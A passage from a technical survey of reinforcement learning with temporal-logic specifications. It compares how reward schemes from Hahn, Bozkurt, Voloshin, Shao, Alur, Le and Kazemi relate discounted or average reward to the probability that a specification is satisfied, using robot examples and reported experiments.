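For a safety formula the error can be worse. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 when it enters the stairwell. A enters it at once with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays safe forever, while B starts a patrol that has a 0.005 probability of ending in the stairwell at each step. A satisfies the formula with probability 0.5, and B with probability 0, because the patrol almost surely ends in the stairwell. At γ = 0.99, A is worth −0.5 and B about −0.33, so the agent chooses B because discounting reduces the penalty for later violations.

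These results leave the designer two options. The first is to change the environment or the discounting along with the reward, as Hahn and colleagues do. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also does this, with a discounting mechanism based on the formula. The next section covers these schemes. The second option is to drop discounting and use average reward. Alur and colleagues show that this is enough for reaching a goal and for safety, but a later section explains why it has problems with GF a.

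### Rewards for the margin of success

Many robot tasks end after a known number of steps, so the agent can score a whole run once it is over. Signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measured quantities such as distance, gives each finite run a numerical margin instead of a yes or no. For "always stay at least one metre from the stairwell", the margin is the smallest distance during the run minus one metre. For an "eventually" formula, it is the highest margin reached at any moment in the run, and for a conjunction, it is the lower of the two parts' margins.

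*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* builds a reward from such margins. A temporal behavior tree combines signal temporal logic formulas using nodes such as "this, then that" or "at least two of these three". After each step, the method computes the margin Φₜ of the run so far and gives the agent a reward proportional to γΦₜ − Φₜ₋₁. In the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, the intermediate margins cancel, leaving only the first and last.

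Two further terms keep the reward informative. Violating a safety requirement fixes the margin for the rest of the run, so the agent receives an additional penalty at each step in violation. When several subtasks run in parallel, the agent is rewarded for progress on any of them, and these rewards also cancel over the episode. Apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state, the total reward is U, the discounted final margin minus the accumulated safety penalties. The progress rewards therefore do not change the ranking of policies, and any distortion comes from averaging U over random runs.

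Averaging can favour frequent large margins over certain success, but the expected score still gives a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. A failed run has a score U of at most zero, and a successful run scores at most the largest attainable value, U*, so the expected score is at most U* times the probability of success. The two are equal only if every success scores U* and every failure scores zero, so narrow successes make the bound loose.

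Severe failures can also reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose that U* is 1 and that one policy scores 1 in 99% of its runs and −50 in the rest, for an expected score of 0.49. Another scores 1 in 60% of its runs and 0 in the rest, for an expected score of 0.6. The agent selects the second policy. The designer may agree with this choice if a score of −50 stands for a fall down the stairs, but it does not maximize the probability of success.

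The problem disappears when the environment is deterministic, there are finitely many actions, and a run with a positive score exists from almost every starting state. Each sequence of actions then leads to one known run, so the best policy picks the run with the highest score, and a positive score means success.

In experiments, the margin reward often did better than rewards with a sounder theoretical basis. Each method trained for two million steps with 20 random seeds, and its score was how often the learned policy met the specification. On a patrol task in a small grid, the margin reward scored 1.00 alone and 0.99 with a curriculum that teaches the subtasks first, while rewards from an LDBA scored 0.40. On a task with continuous movement, in which the agent had to reach a target and avoid hazards, the margin reward scored 0.64 with the curriculum and 0 alone, while the LDBA rewards scored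 0.14.

LDBA rewards like those Hahn and colleagues propose favour the policy most likely to satisfy the formula once their parameter is close enough to one, but they rarely give the agent any feedback early in training. A reward with a slightly wrong optimum can therefore produce a better policy within a fixed training budget. On the harder task, the margin reward alone scored 0, which suggests that the curriculum mattered at least as much as the margin. The measured rates don't show whether the policy with the highest expected margin would have been the one most likely to succeed.

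## Reward schemes that become correct as a parameter approaches one

Giving one unit of reward per accepting transition favours fast policies over reliable ones. A better score would give every successful run the same value and every failed run almost nothing. The score 1 − ζᴺ comes close to this, where N is the number of accepting transitions in a run and ζ (zeta) is a number just below one. A successful run has infinitely many accepting transitions, so it scores exactly 1 regardless of pace. With ζ = 0.999, a failed run with ten accepting transitions scores about 0.01, but one with a thousand scores about 0.63. The schemes below all give out some version of this score step by step, and they become correct as ζ, or a discount factor in its place, approaches one.

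### A terminal state behind every accepting transition

Hahn and colleagues add to the product MDP a terminal state t that the agent can never leave. Each accepting transition leads to t with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise goes to the same state as before. The agent earns one unit per step in t and nothing elsewhere, so a policy's average reward equals p, its probability of ever reaching t. A run that would have taken N accepting transitions avoids t with probability ζᴺ.

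Their proof compares p with a, the policy's true probability of satisfying the Büchi condition in the product. It is enough to consider memoryless, deterministic policies. Under such a policy, a run almost surely ends in a recurrent set, meaning a set of states that it never leaves and in which it visits every state infinitely often. Two inequalities follow:

- p is at least a. If the recurrent set contains an accepting transition, the run would take it infinitely often, so it reaches t with probability 1.
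- p is at most a + (1 − ζ)·f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run enters a recurrent set. A failing run takes no accepting transitions after that point. If it takes k of them beforehand, it has k chances of 1 − ζ each to reach t, so it gets there with probability at most k(1 − ζ).

Since f is finite, p converges to a as ζ approaches one.

The agent chooses the right policy if ζ is close enough to one. Let f_max be the largest value of f over all memoryless policies and starting states. It measures how many accepting transitions a run can take before it settles. Let δ be the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the best suboptimal policy. If (1 − ζ)·f_max < δ, a suboptimal policy with satisfaction probability a has p below a + δ, which is at most the best policy's satisfaction probability. The best policy's p is at least its satisfaction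 probability, so the agent prefers the best policy. Because the product has finitely many memoryless, deterministic policies, f_max is finite, δ is positive, and such a ζ exists.

In the building with the wall charger and the slippery charging mat, the best policy goes north and succeeds with probability 0.8. A robot that instead makes the automaton's jump on the mat takes ten accepting transitions on average and then fails. Its probability of reaching t is (1 − ζ)/(1 − 0.9ζ), which is 0.91 at ζ = 0.5, 0.53 at ζ = 0.9 and 0.09 at ζ = 0.99. Below about ζ = 0.71 this exceeds 0.8, so the robot goes south and satisfies the formula with probability 0. Here f_max is 10 and δ is 0.8, so the theorem requires ζ above 0.92, which is somewhat higher than necessary.

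A larger f_max or a smaller δ makes the requirement stricter. With f_max = 100 and δ = 0.01, the condition becomes (1 − ζ)·100 < 0.01, so ζ must be above 0.9999.

If some policy succeeds with probability 1, every ζ strictly between 0 and 1 is correct. That policy has p = 1, and any policy that can fail has p below 1, because it has a positive probability of reaching a rejecting recurrent set without passing through t. Hahn and colleagues tested the scheme on 21 models, and the learned probabilities agreed with exact calculation. But the maximum probability was 1 in 19 of them, so the tests give little evidence about how hard the threshold is to find.

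One experiment shows what happens at low ζ. The model "deferred" has 41 states and a single decision. Action a leads through a chain of accepting transitions to a non-accepting end component, so it satisfies the objective with probability 0. Action b leads through a chain of non-accepting transitions to an accepting end component, so it satisfies the objective with probability 1. For each value of ζ, the results are averaged over five Q-learning runs, each with 20,000 episodes of 80 steps.

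At low ζ, Q-learning valued the two actions equally. The tool chose between tied actions at random, so the policy satisfied the formula with probability 0.5. As ζ rose, the estimated value of action a fell until the tool stopped treating the actions as tied, and the satisfaction probability jumped to 1. The estimate reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

This does not contradict the theorem, since b is strictly better for every ζ below one. But if the first chain has 20 accepting transitions, then at ζ = 0.5 action a has p = 1 − 0.5²⁰, which differs from 1 by about one in a million. A learner that estimates values from samples cannot rely on such a small difference.

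### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues leave the transitions of the product unchanged and spread the score over visits to accepting states. Each visit earns 1 − γ_B and multiplies all later rewards by γ_B. With γ_B = 0.99, successive visits add 0.01, 0.0099, 0.009801 and so on, for a total of 1 − 0.99ᴺ after N visits. γ_B therefore has the same role as ζ.

In every other state, rewards shrink by a second factor γ, also below one. This gives Q-learning a unique solution to converge to, as explained below, but it means that delay again lowers the return. To keep this effect small, γ has to approach one much faster than γ_B, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to zero.

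For example, in a loop that is certain to continue forever, with one accepting state followed by n other states, the value of the accepting state should be 1 but is (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B·γⁿ).

| Other states in the loop (n) | Value with γ_B = γ = 0.99 | Value with γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The right-hand column uses the values that Bozkurt and colleagues chose for their experiments. These values fix the earlier example, in which the robot could shuttle safely to a charger or take a ramp that led to a permanent dock with probability 0.6. Shuttling is now worth 0.999 and the ramp about 0.6, so the robot shuttles. But if a round trip to the charger takes a thousand steps, shuttling is worth only 0.50, and the robot takes the ramp again.

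Their limit theorem states that, under the condition on the two discount factors, the discounted value converges to the satisfaction probability for every policy and state as γ approaches one. For successful runs, this follows from the expression above, since the ratio condition pushes the value of the loop to 1 for any fixed n. A failing run earns reward only for accepting visits before it enters its final recurrent set, and the sum of those rewards goes to zero as γ_B approaches one. Again, beyond some threshold, the optimal policy for the reward also maximizes the satisfaction probability. The threshold depends on the smallest positive difference between the satisfaction probabilities of two policies, which a learner does not know.

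In the first case study, a robot on a grid had to settle in one of two kinds of safe cell without entering an unsafe cell. The shortest route from one corner carried a risk of 0.2, and after 100,000 episodes of 100 steps the learned policy took a detour that succeeds almost surely. The estimated probabilities were noticeably off in two cells next to unsafe ones, where each run returns either nearly 1 or 0, making the average noisy. In a second task, a robot looking after a baby learned the intended patrol. This task required an automaton with 47 states and a product with 940.

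In *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019) use a single discount factor, which is simpler. Their automaton can have several accepting sets, and the agent earns a fixed reward for visiting one it has not yet visited in the current round. They claim that maximizing the accumulated reward maximizes the satisfaction probability. In response to criticism by Hahn and colleagues, they say that the discount factor may equal one because learning proceeds in episodes.

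Even without a discount, the agent can still favor speed. In an episode of limited length, a fast but risky route can earn more on average than a slow but safe one, as the ramp did. Without a time limit, both routes have infinite expected reward, so the agent cannot rank them.

### Discounting only at accepting visits

*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) uses eventual discounting, in which each visit to an accepting state gives a reward of 1 and discounts all later rewards by γ. Steps in other states add no discount. A run with N accepting visits therefore has a return of 1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹ = (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ), which is the terminal-state score 1 − γᴺ divided by the constant 1 − γ. Apart from placing acceptance on states rather than transitions, eventual discounting ranks policies exactly as the terminal state does with ζ = γ,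 without altering the environment.

Let V be a policy's expected reward under this scheme, P its satisfaction probability, and O the average number of accepting visits in its failing runs. Voloshin and colleagues prove that (1 − γ)·V differs from P by at most log(1/γ)·O. It follows that the policy with the highest V falls short of the best satisfaction probability by at most

2 · log(1/γ) · (the largest O of any policy).

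For γ near one, log(1/γ) is almost equal to 1 − γ. If the largest O is 100 and γ is 0.9999, the loss is at most 0.02. The proof also shows that (1 − γ)·V is never below P, which makes the factor 2 unnecessary and lowers the bound to 0.01.

The bound doesn't contain δ, so a designer needs δ only to guarantee the exact optimum and can ignore it if a loss of 0.01 is acceptable. Hahn and colleagues state only the threshold, but their inequalities imply the same kind of bound. Voloshin and colleagues also avoid a second discount factor and the limit condition that ties it to the first.

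Their experiments compare learning with and without a replay method, described in a later section, on a grid, a Pacman game, a continuous plane and a simplified driving simulator. The experiments do not compare eventual discounting with the older schemes. In the continuous worlds, the researchers judged success from the agent's trajectories because computing the satisfaction probability there is an open problem.

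### Rewards that grow with the number of accepting visits

The schemes so far treat all accepting visits much alike, but a run that has already made many is more likely to succeed. Shao uses this by adding a counter n to the product, which counts accepting visits up to a fixed limit K. An accepting visit earns R_n, which may be any positive number up to a bound U, and discounts later rewards by a factor of 1 − R_n. Other steps use an ordinary discount factor γ. With K = 0 there is only one reward level, and the scheme becomes that of Bozkurt and colleagues with γ_B = 1 − U.

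In Shao's motivating example, a grid's top row contains accepting states that are easy to reach but lead to a dead end. The best route goes through a gate that sends the agent the right way only some of the time. In the experiments, the reward rises linearly with the number n of earlier accepting visits, R_n = U·n/K, so the first visit earns nothing. With K = 10 and U = 0.1, ten accepting visits followed by failure earn about 0.37, compared with 0.65 if every visit earned the full rate. This makes the top row less attractive, while an agent that stays in an accepting end component soon earns the full rate.

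The Q-table does not need a separate entry for each counter value, because the best action does not depend on the counter. Shao proves that learning with this smaller table converges when the states and actions are finite and the parameters are suitable. On the gate task, averaged over 100 runs, learning with the counter alone reached the optimal policy faster and more steadily than the terminal-state and two-discount schemes. The method of Hasanbeig and colleagues did not converge to the optimal policy.

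| Scheme | Reward | Discount at accepting visits | Discount elsewhere | Knowledge needed to guarantee the best policy | When the agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state (Hahn and colleagues) | 1 per step in t | none, but the run continues with probability ζ | none | f_max and δ | only after reaching t, on average after 1/(1 − ζ) accepting transitions |
| Two factors (Bozkurt and colleagues) | 1 − γ_B | γ_B | γ, much closer to one | f_max, δ and the time between accepting visits and before success | a little at every accepting visit |
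| Eventual discounting (Voloshin and colleagues) | 1 | γ | none | largest O, and δ | one unit at every accepting visit |
| Counter (Shao) | R_n, at most U | 1 − R_n | γ | as for two factors | at every accepting visit, less at first |

### Why the threshold depends on the environment

The designer has to choose ζ before learning, but which values work depends on the unknown environment. In the building with the mat, suppose the robot slides off with probability r at each step instead of 0.1. The value of jumping on the mat is then (1 − ζ)/(1 − (1 − r)ζ). At ζ = 0.9999 and r = 0.000001, this is 0.99, so the agent prefers the mat to the wall charger and almost surely fails. Raising ζ to 0.9999999 makes the agent choose the charger, but the new value fails in turn for a mat with r = 0.000000001. If r is exactly zero, going to the mat is the right decision. No fixed ζ is correct for all these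 buildings, for the same reason that no ordinary discount factor worked for every version of Alur and colleagues' example with the waiting state.

A designer who knows something about the environment could try to bound the parameter. Shao's thesis suggests U = 1/C, where C is the expected number of accepting visits before a failing run settles, and a matching formula for γ. If only the number of states |S| and the smallest non-zero transition probability p_min are known, it bounds C by |S|/p_min. The arguments for the formulas and for the bound on C both have gaps.

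First, U = 1/C leaves out δ. Suppose one action leads to permanent success with probability 0.6 and otherwise to immediate failure, while another leads to ten accepting visits followed by certain failure. Then C is 10 and U is 0.1. If every visit earns the full rate, the second action is worth 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so the agent prefers it to the first, which is worth 0.6. The theorem in the thesis still holds, because it states only that some suitable U and γ exist.

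The second gap is that C can be far larger than |S|/p_min. Suppose a robot is on a staircase with five accepting landings and a trap above the fifth. At each time step it climbs one level with probability 0.1 and otherwise falls back to the first landing. There are six states, so |S|/p_min is 60. But the robot must climb five times in a row to reach the trap, which takes about 111,000 steps on average, all of them accepting visits. C is always at most |S|/(p_min^|S|), since from any state some path of at most |S| steps leads to a recurrent set. For the 80-state product in the first case study of Bozkurt and colleagues, where p_min is 0.1, this bound is 8 × 10⁸¹. So |S| and p_min are enough to bound C in theory, but nobody could train with a parameter as close to one as this bound requires.

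With infinitely many policies, there may be no threshold. Voloshin and colleagues describe policies that go round a required loop arbitrarily often before they fail, which makes the largest O infinite and their bound vacuous. They say nobody could tell such policies from successful ones "until the heat death of the universe". They correctly add that computers have finite precision, which makes the number of policies finite and the bound meaningful, but the resulting number can be as useless as the one for the 80-state product.

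### Why learning slows near one

Setting the parameter far above any plausible threshold is safe in theory but slows training. With the terminal state, the agent earns its first reward after 1/(1 − ζ) accepting transitions on average, which is 10,000 at ζ = 0.9999. If accepting transitions are ten steps apart, that is 100,000 steps. In the "deferred" experiment, an 80-step episode had at most a 0.8% chance of reaching the terminal state at this ζ, compared with at most 55% at ζ = 0.99.

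The rewards arrive more often, but each one is small. If the agent never leaves an accepting state whose true value is 1 and whose table entry starts at zero, each Q-learning update with learning rate α closes a fraction α(1 − γ_B) of the remaining gap between the entry and the true value. With α = 0.1, the entry reaches 0.5 after about 690 updates at γ_B = 0.99 and after about 69,000 at γ_B = 0.9999. Eventual discounting gives larger rewards, but its values are larger by the same factor, so it closes the gap at the same relative speed.

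Moderately cautious settings need not hurt learning much. When Shao varied the settings on the gate task, U = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 each prevented the agent from finding the optimal policy, while U = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 did no harm. That environment is small, though, and an agent can make at most ten accepting visits in passing.

Keeping the parameter below its limit helps even when no policy can succeed. In one test by Hasanbeig and colleagues, a robot with a noisy controller had to keep visiting two places forever and never touch an obstacle. It was bound to hit one eventually, so every policy had satisfaction probability 0 and that probability could not be used to rank them. Their method still returned a policy, which they describe as the closest to satisfying the formula. The score 1 − ζᴺ also separates such policies, since it is higher for a robot that completes more visits before it fails.

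### When the value equations have more than one solution

Even with the right parameter, Q-learning can converge to the wrong values. It searches for values that satisfy the Bellman equation, in which a state's value equals the reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state under the best action. If non-accepting steps are undiscounted, this equation can have many solutions. In the building with the mat, for example, hall and mat could both have the value 0.8, 0.9 or 1. The terminal-state scheme and eventual discounting both have this problem, although the quantity they define is correct.

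Bozkurt and colleagues warn that if all entries start at 1 in the terminal-state scheme, no update can lower any of them. An exact calculation avoids this problem by starting from zero, but sampling does not always avoid it. A lucky streak at the wall charger can raise the estimate for the hall to 0.9, and the estimate for the mat follows. When the estimate for going north later falls back to 0.8, the hall and mat estimates stay at 0.9 because each is updated from the other. The greedy policy then goes south and never jumps, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0.

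A second discount factor below one removes the false solutions. The mat is now worth slightly less than the hall, because the robot loses time before it slides back, so their values can no longer stay inflated indefinitely. But the correction is slow. At γ = 0.99999, each exact update of both states reduces the inflated value by one part in 100,000, so it takes about 11,800 updates to fall from 0.9 to 0.8.

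For a fixed policy, the undiscounted equation leaves one number undetermined for each recurrent set without accepting transitions. Setting these numbers to zero makes the solution unique. The learner knows the automaton, so it can do this for automaton states from which acceptance is impossible, and Hasanbeig and colleagues end an episode on entering such a state. But in the loop between hall and mat, the automaton is in a state from which it could still accept. The loop never leads to acceptance under this policy, but that depends on the environment's transitions, which a model-free learner does not estimate.

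Correct values do not always identify a correct policy. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a single state with two actions that both return to it, one by an accepting transition and the other by an ordinary one. Without discounting, both actions have value 1 because the agent can always take the accepting one later, but an agent that always takes the ordinary one never succeeds. Their tool therefore chooses at random among all actions with the maximum value, which is enough to take the accepting transition infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.99999 on ordinary steps, the accepting action is better by 0.00001, which sampling noise can easily hide.

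## Reward machines and average rewards

The schemes based on ζ or γ_B are correct only when the parameter is past a threshold that depends on the unknown environment. Average reward has no such parameter because it weights every step equally. Whether it can exactly replace the satisfaction probability as the objective depends on how the reward may use the past. Reward machines, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018 and developed further in 2022, are the usual way to let rewards depend on the past.

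### How a reward machine works

A reward machine consists of a finite set of machine states U, a starting state u₀, a transition function δᵤ and a reward function δᵣ. After each environment step, δᵤ maps the current machine state and the new label to the next machine state. The reward function δᵣ gives the reward, which depends on the machine state and, in Toro Icarte and colleagues' version, on the cell, the action and the next cell. Alur and colleagues also define an "abstract" machine, whose rewards depend only on the machine state and the label, so it works unchanged in any environment with the same labels. An ordinary reward function is a reward machine with one state.

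Suppose the delivery robot has to fetch coffee and take it to the office without touching a plant. The reward machine has four states: no coffee, carrying, delivered and failed.

| Machine state | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee | coffee | carrying | 0 |
| no coffee | plant | failed | 0 |
| carrying | office | delivered | 1 |
| carrying | plant | failed | 0 |

Any other label leaves the state unchanged and earns no reward. The episode ends at "delivered" or "failed". A robot that passes the office, the coffee machine, the corridor and the office again earns 0, 0, 0 and 1. A reward that depended only on the robot's cell would be the same for both visits to the office.

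The agent treats each pair of cell and machine state as one state, as in the product MDP. On the three-by-three grid this gives 36 pairs, and Q-learning applies as usual. Because the designer wrote the machine, the learner can also calculate the reward a step would have given in the other machine states. The methods in the section on faster learning use this calculation.

### Formulas over finite traces

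Software can automatically build a reward machine for a formula in LTLf, the finite-trace version of LTL. Every LTLf formula has a deterministic finite automaton that is in an accepting state exactly when the trace so far satisfies the formula. The automaton becomes a reward machine if each move from a non-accepting to an accepting state earns 1, each move back earns −1, and all other steps earn 0. The trace counts as non-accepted before the first label. The rewards add up to 1 if the complete trace satisfies the formula and to 0 otherwise, so the expected total reward equals the satisfaction probability.

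For example, G(request → F delivery) requires a delivery to follow every request. The first label gives a reward of 1 if it contains no request. A later request gives −1, and the next delivery gives 1. If the episode ends with a request outstanding, the total is 0. The translation is exact, but in the worst case the size of the automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

This equality does not hold under discounting. If all episodes have the same length, the designer can instead give a single reward at the end, because discounting shrinks every success by the same factor. If lengths vary, late successes count for less, as they did for F goal.

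An infinite run has no last step, and the running total for G(request → F delivery) can alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The machine therefore has to spread its rewards over the whole run, and the learner needs a rule for combining infinitely many rewards. Alur and colleagues proved that discounted sums fail even for reaching a goal, however much memory the machine has, which leaves average reward.

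### Exact translations for goals and safety

The average reward of a policy is the limit, as t grows, of its expected reward per step over the first t steps. If this limit does not exist, the definition uses the lower limit.

For reaching a goal, Alur and colleagues use an abstract machine with two states. It outputs 0 in the first state until it reads the goal label, then moves permanently to the second state, where it outputs 1 at every step. A run that reaches the goal has an average reward of 1 no matter how late it arrives, since a finite number of zeros doesn't change the long-run average. Other runs average 0, so a policy's average reward equals its probability of reaching the goal. For safety, the machine changes state at the forbidden label instead, and outputs 1 before it and 0 afterwards.

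This is the paper's Theorem 2, and it fixes the problem in the example where an agent chose a 50% chance of immediate success over a slow but certain route. The certain route now has value 1 and the gamble has value 0.5, even if the certain route takes 2,000 steps on average.

The idea also covers the coffee task on infinite runs, where the robot must avoid the plant even after the delivery. The machine outputs 1 per step in "delivered" and moves from there to "failed" if it reads the plant label. The idea works for every obligation formula, because a deterministic automaton for such a formula eventually settles in a part where either every run succeeds or every run fails.

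### Why labels are not enough for GF b

A run can satisfy GF b even if b becomes arbitrarily rare, but average reward depends on how often b occurs. A designer could try to compensate for the gaps between visits by having the machine output 1 at every step within 100 steps of the last b. A robot that reaches the charger every 50 steps then earns the full average of 1. But one that reaches it every 10,000 steps earns about 0.01, although it also satisfies GF charger with certainty. An agent maximizing average reward would prefer to this second policy a gamble that puts it at a charger permanently with probability 0.5.

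Theorem 3 of Alur and colleagues shows that for every abstract machine, some environment has a policy that is optimal for the average reward but not for GF b.

1. The machine has finitely many states, so if it reads b at every step, it eventually goes round a cycle, and likewise if it never reads b. Every cycle of the first type must have a higher average reward than every cycle of the second type. Otherwise, an agent that could choose between them would have no reason to choose the one that satisfies the formula. Because there are finitely many cycles without repeated states, the difference is at least some ε > 0.
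2. Some cycle without b passes through a machine state from which the machine can read b once and later return. Let the environment produce m rounds of the cycle without b, then this detour, and then repeat the whole pattern forever. The label b occurs infinitely often, but for large m the average reward is within ε/2 of the cycle without b.
3. The agent chooses between this pattern and an action that leads to b at every step with probability p and to a dead end otherwise. If p is just below 1, the second action earns more, but it satisfies GF b with probability p instead of 1.

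A similar construction gives a counterexample for FG b. A run in which b is false once every m steps violates the formula, but its average reward is almost as high as that of a run in which b always holds. An agent that maximizes average reward therefore prefers it to a route that satisfies the formula with probability 0.9.

The proof fixes the reward machine first, then the environment. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine could succeed if it were built for a particular set of states and actions, but without knowledge of the transition probabilities.

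### A machine that records the environment

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) showed that ω-regular objectives can be translated into average rewards, but only if the rewards can depend on memory of earlier steps. In its Proposition 4, a car can idle at home or drive to a petrol station and back, and it must visit the station exactly once. Every successful run eventually idles forever, so its average reward is the reward for idling. A car that never leaves home earns the same average reward but fails the objective. No memoryless reward can distinguish the two, even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities.

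In that example, the automaton's state would supply the missing memory. Their second example, retold here with the delivery robot, shows why this is not enough in general. The task is GF charger. From the hall, the robot can either take a ramp or wait for a lift. The ramp leads to a permanent dock with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a stairwell without an exit. The lift arrives with probability 0.001 at each step, takes the robot to a charger upstairs, and returns it to the hall one step later.

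Waiting satisfies the formula with probability 1. But if the ramp were safe and the lift never came, the robot should take the ramp, so a step at the dock must give more reward than a step of waiting. If the lift comes extremely rarely, it hardly changes the average reward of waiting, so the robot takes the risky ramp. The automaton for GF charger does not help, because what matters is whether a lift exists.

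The machine of Le and colleagues therefore reads complete transitions instead of labels. It stores three things:

- the state q of a deterministic Rabin automaton for the formula;
- the set E of all product transitions that the run has taken so far;
- a flag, which is initially up.

At each step, the machine treats E as the complete product MDP and looks for accepting end components in which each state has exactly one allowed action. The reward is 1 if the current product state belongs to such a component and the flag is up, and 0 otherwise. If several such components contain the state, the machine uses a fixed ordering to select one. If the agent takes any action other than the one the selected component allows in that state, the flag goes down and stays down until the agent takes a transition that is not yet in E.

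In the example, a waiting robot earns nothing at first, since E contains only the loop in the hall. After the first trip in the lift, E contains a component with the hall and the upstairs charger. From then on, as long as the robot keeps waiting for the lift, it earns 1 at every step, including the thousand or so steps between visits to the charger. Its average reward is 1, and would still be 1 if the lift came once in a million steps. Taking the ramp gives an average of 0.9, so the agent waits. The reward no longer depends on how often the robot visits the charger, because the robot earns it for staying in a component where visits are certain to recur.

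The restriction to one action per state prevents a loophole. If the hall also had a "rest" action, the hall and the charger would still form an accepting end component with both actions allowed, and a robot could rest forever without leaving it. Because the machine prescribes waiting, resting lowers the flag.

The set E can be misleading early in a run. In the building with the slippery mat and the formula FG charger, E lacks the transition for sliding off the mat until the robot first slides, so the machine outputs 1 at each step on the mat. The slide adds that transition to E, the apparent component disappears, and the rewards stop. If the agent takes an action in a state infinitely often, it almost surely sees every possible outcome, so such mistakes last only a finite time and do not affect the average. Since the number of transitions is finite, E eventually stops growing. After that,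 the flag can no longer recover, and every run has an average of exactly 0 or 1.

Le and colleagues prove that a policy's average reward never exceeds its satisfaction probability, and that for every policy there is another whose average reward is at least the first policy's satisfaction probability. The highest average reward therefore equals the highest satisfaction probability, and every policy that maximizes average reward also maximizes satisfaction probability (Theorem 12). A policy within 0.01 of the highest average reward is also within 0.01 of the highest satisfaction probability. This guarantee doesn't require choosing a ζ or a discount factor.

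The drawback is the size of the machine. For the three-by-three grid with four actions and a two-state automaton, there are 18 product states and 9 possible next cells, which gives 648 possible transitions and about 10¹⁹⁵ possible sets E. A single run passes through few of these sets because E only grows, but different runs collect the transitions in different orders. If the designer knows in advance which transitions have non-zero probability, the machine does not need to store E and is about as small as the automaton. Like a model-based learner, the large machine records which transitions exist, but it does not record how likely they are.

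The machine also makes the learning problem harder, because the agent can never return to a smaller E. Standard average-reward algorithms assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Le and colleagues therefore give their own algorithm, which finds an optimal policy in the limit but without a bound on how long this takes (see the next section).

### Learning in one unending run

Most of the methods described so far return the robot to its starting position after each episode. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) drops these resets but restricts both the environment and the formula. The environment must be communicating, which means that for any two states some policy gets the agent from the first to the second. The formula must be an absolute liveness formula, which means that any sequence satisfying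 it still does so when a finite sequence is added to the front. F charger, GF charger and FG charger qualify, but G ¬stairwell does not.

Replacing any satisfiable formula φ with Fφ produces an absolute liveness formula. For the running example, this gives GF charger ∧ FG ¬stairwell, which allows the robot to fall down the stairs any finite number of times. That may be acceptable during training, but it is a much weaker requirement than never falling.

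Under these two restrictions, the maximum satisfaction probability is always 0 or 1. If the product has an accepting end component, the agent can reach it with certainty because no mistake is permanent. For example, a robot that misses the dock can climb the stairs and try again. This largely removes the choice between a fast, risky policy and a slow, certain one, where the reward of one unit per accepting transition favored the wrong policy.

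The automaton can still get stuck. For FG a ∨ FG ¬a, the agent has to commit to one half of the formula, and the automaton cannot go back after a wrong jump. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that resets the automaton to its starting state without moving the robot. Finitely many resets do no harm, because the finite beginning of a run doesn't affect whether it satisfies the formula. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition, a negative reward c for each reset, and 0 otherwise.

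The agent learns from these rewards with differential Q-learning, which replaces discounting with a running estimate r̄ of the average reward. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it computes the error r − r̄ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) and adds a small fraction of it to both Q(s, a) and r̄. Subtracting r̄ at every step keeps the values finite. The method converges in communicating environments if, among other conditions, the agent updates every entry of Q infinitely often and at comparable rates.

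Using the penalty c reintroduces a threshold. Suppose that for GF charger ∧ FG ¬stairwell, a fast patrol reaches the charger every second step but falls with probability 0.001 per step, while a safe patrol reaches it every tenth step. After each fall, the robot climbs out and resets the automaton. The fast patrol never satisfies the formula, but it earns about 0.5 + 0.001c per step, compared with 0.1 for the safe one. The agent chooses the safe patrol only if c is below about −400. If the robot fell once in a million steps, c would have to be below about −400,000.

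Kazemi and colleagues prove that a suitable c always exists, and that it depends on how rarely a policy can reset while still resetting infinitely often. The theorem covers only policies that are memoryless on the product. Without this restriction, a policy for FG a could reset after one step of a, then two, then three, and so on, which gives an average reward of 1 but violates the formula.

The main comparison used training without episodes, with 200 random parameter settings per method and task and 10 million steps per setting. On many tasks, neither the terminal-state scheme nor the scheme with two discount factors found a successful policy under any setting. The average-reward method found a policy with satisfaction probability 1 on every task under at least some settings. But the older methods were designed for episodes, and without episodes an early wrong jump can leave the agent in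 a part of the product from which it cannot recover.

The difference mostly vanished when the older methods could use episodes and a person tuned all the parameters. The average-reward method was the fastest on three of ten tasks and tied on a fourth. On a small grid it took 1 second, compared with 20 for the terminal-state scheme, but on the largest grid it took 16 seconds, compared with about 3 for either older scheme. Eight tasks used c = −1, and one used −150. The section on costs covers Kazemi and colleagues' method for optimizing a second reward among the policies that satisfy the formula.

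### Combining a formula with a reward

A reward machine can express preferences, such as collecting the mail before the coffee so that the coffee stays hot, but it cannot by itself guarantee that the agent completes the task. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office. A wire dangles between rooms A and B. The robot can go the long way round to B and then retrace its steps, or try to repair the wire. Attempting the repair disables the robot with probability 1/5 but otherwise opens a shorter circuit. With one unit of reward per round, the benefit of the shorter circuit outweighs the risk, so the agent attempts the repair, just as it took the ramp to the dock in the earlier example.

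An omega-regular reward machine is a reward machine with some transitions marked as accepting. The agent first maximizes the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often, and then maximizes the discounted reward among the policies that achieve that maximum. If the end of each round is accepting, the robot takes the longer route.

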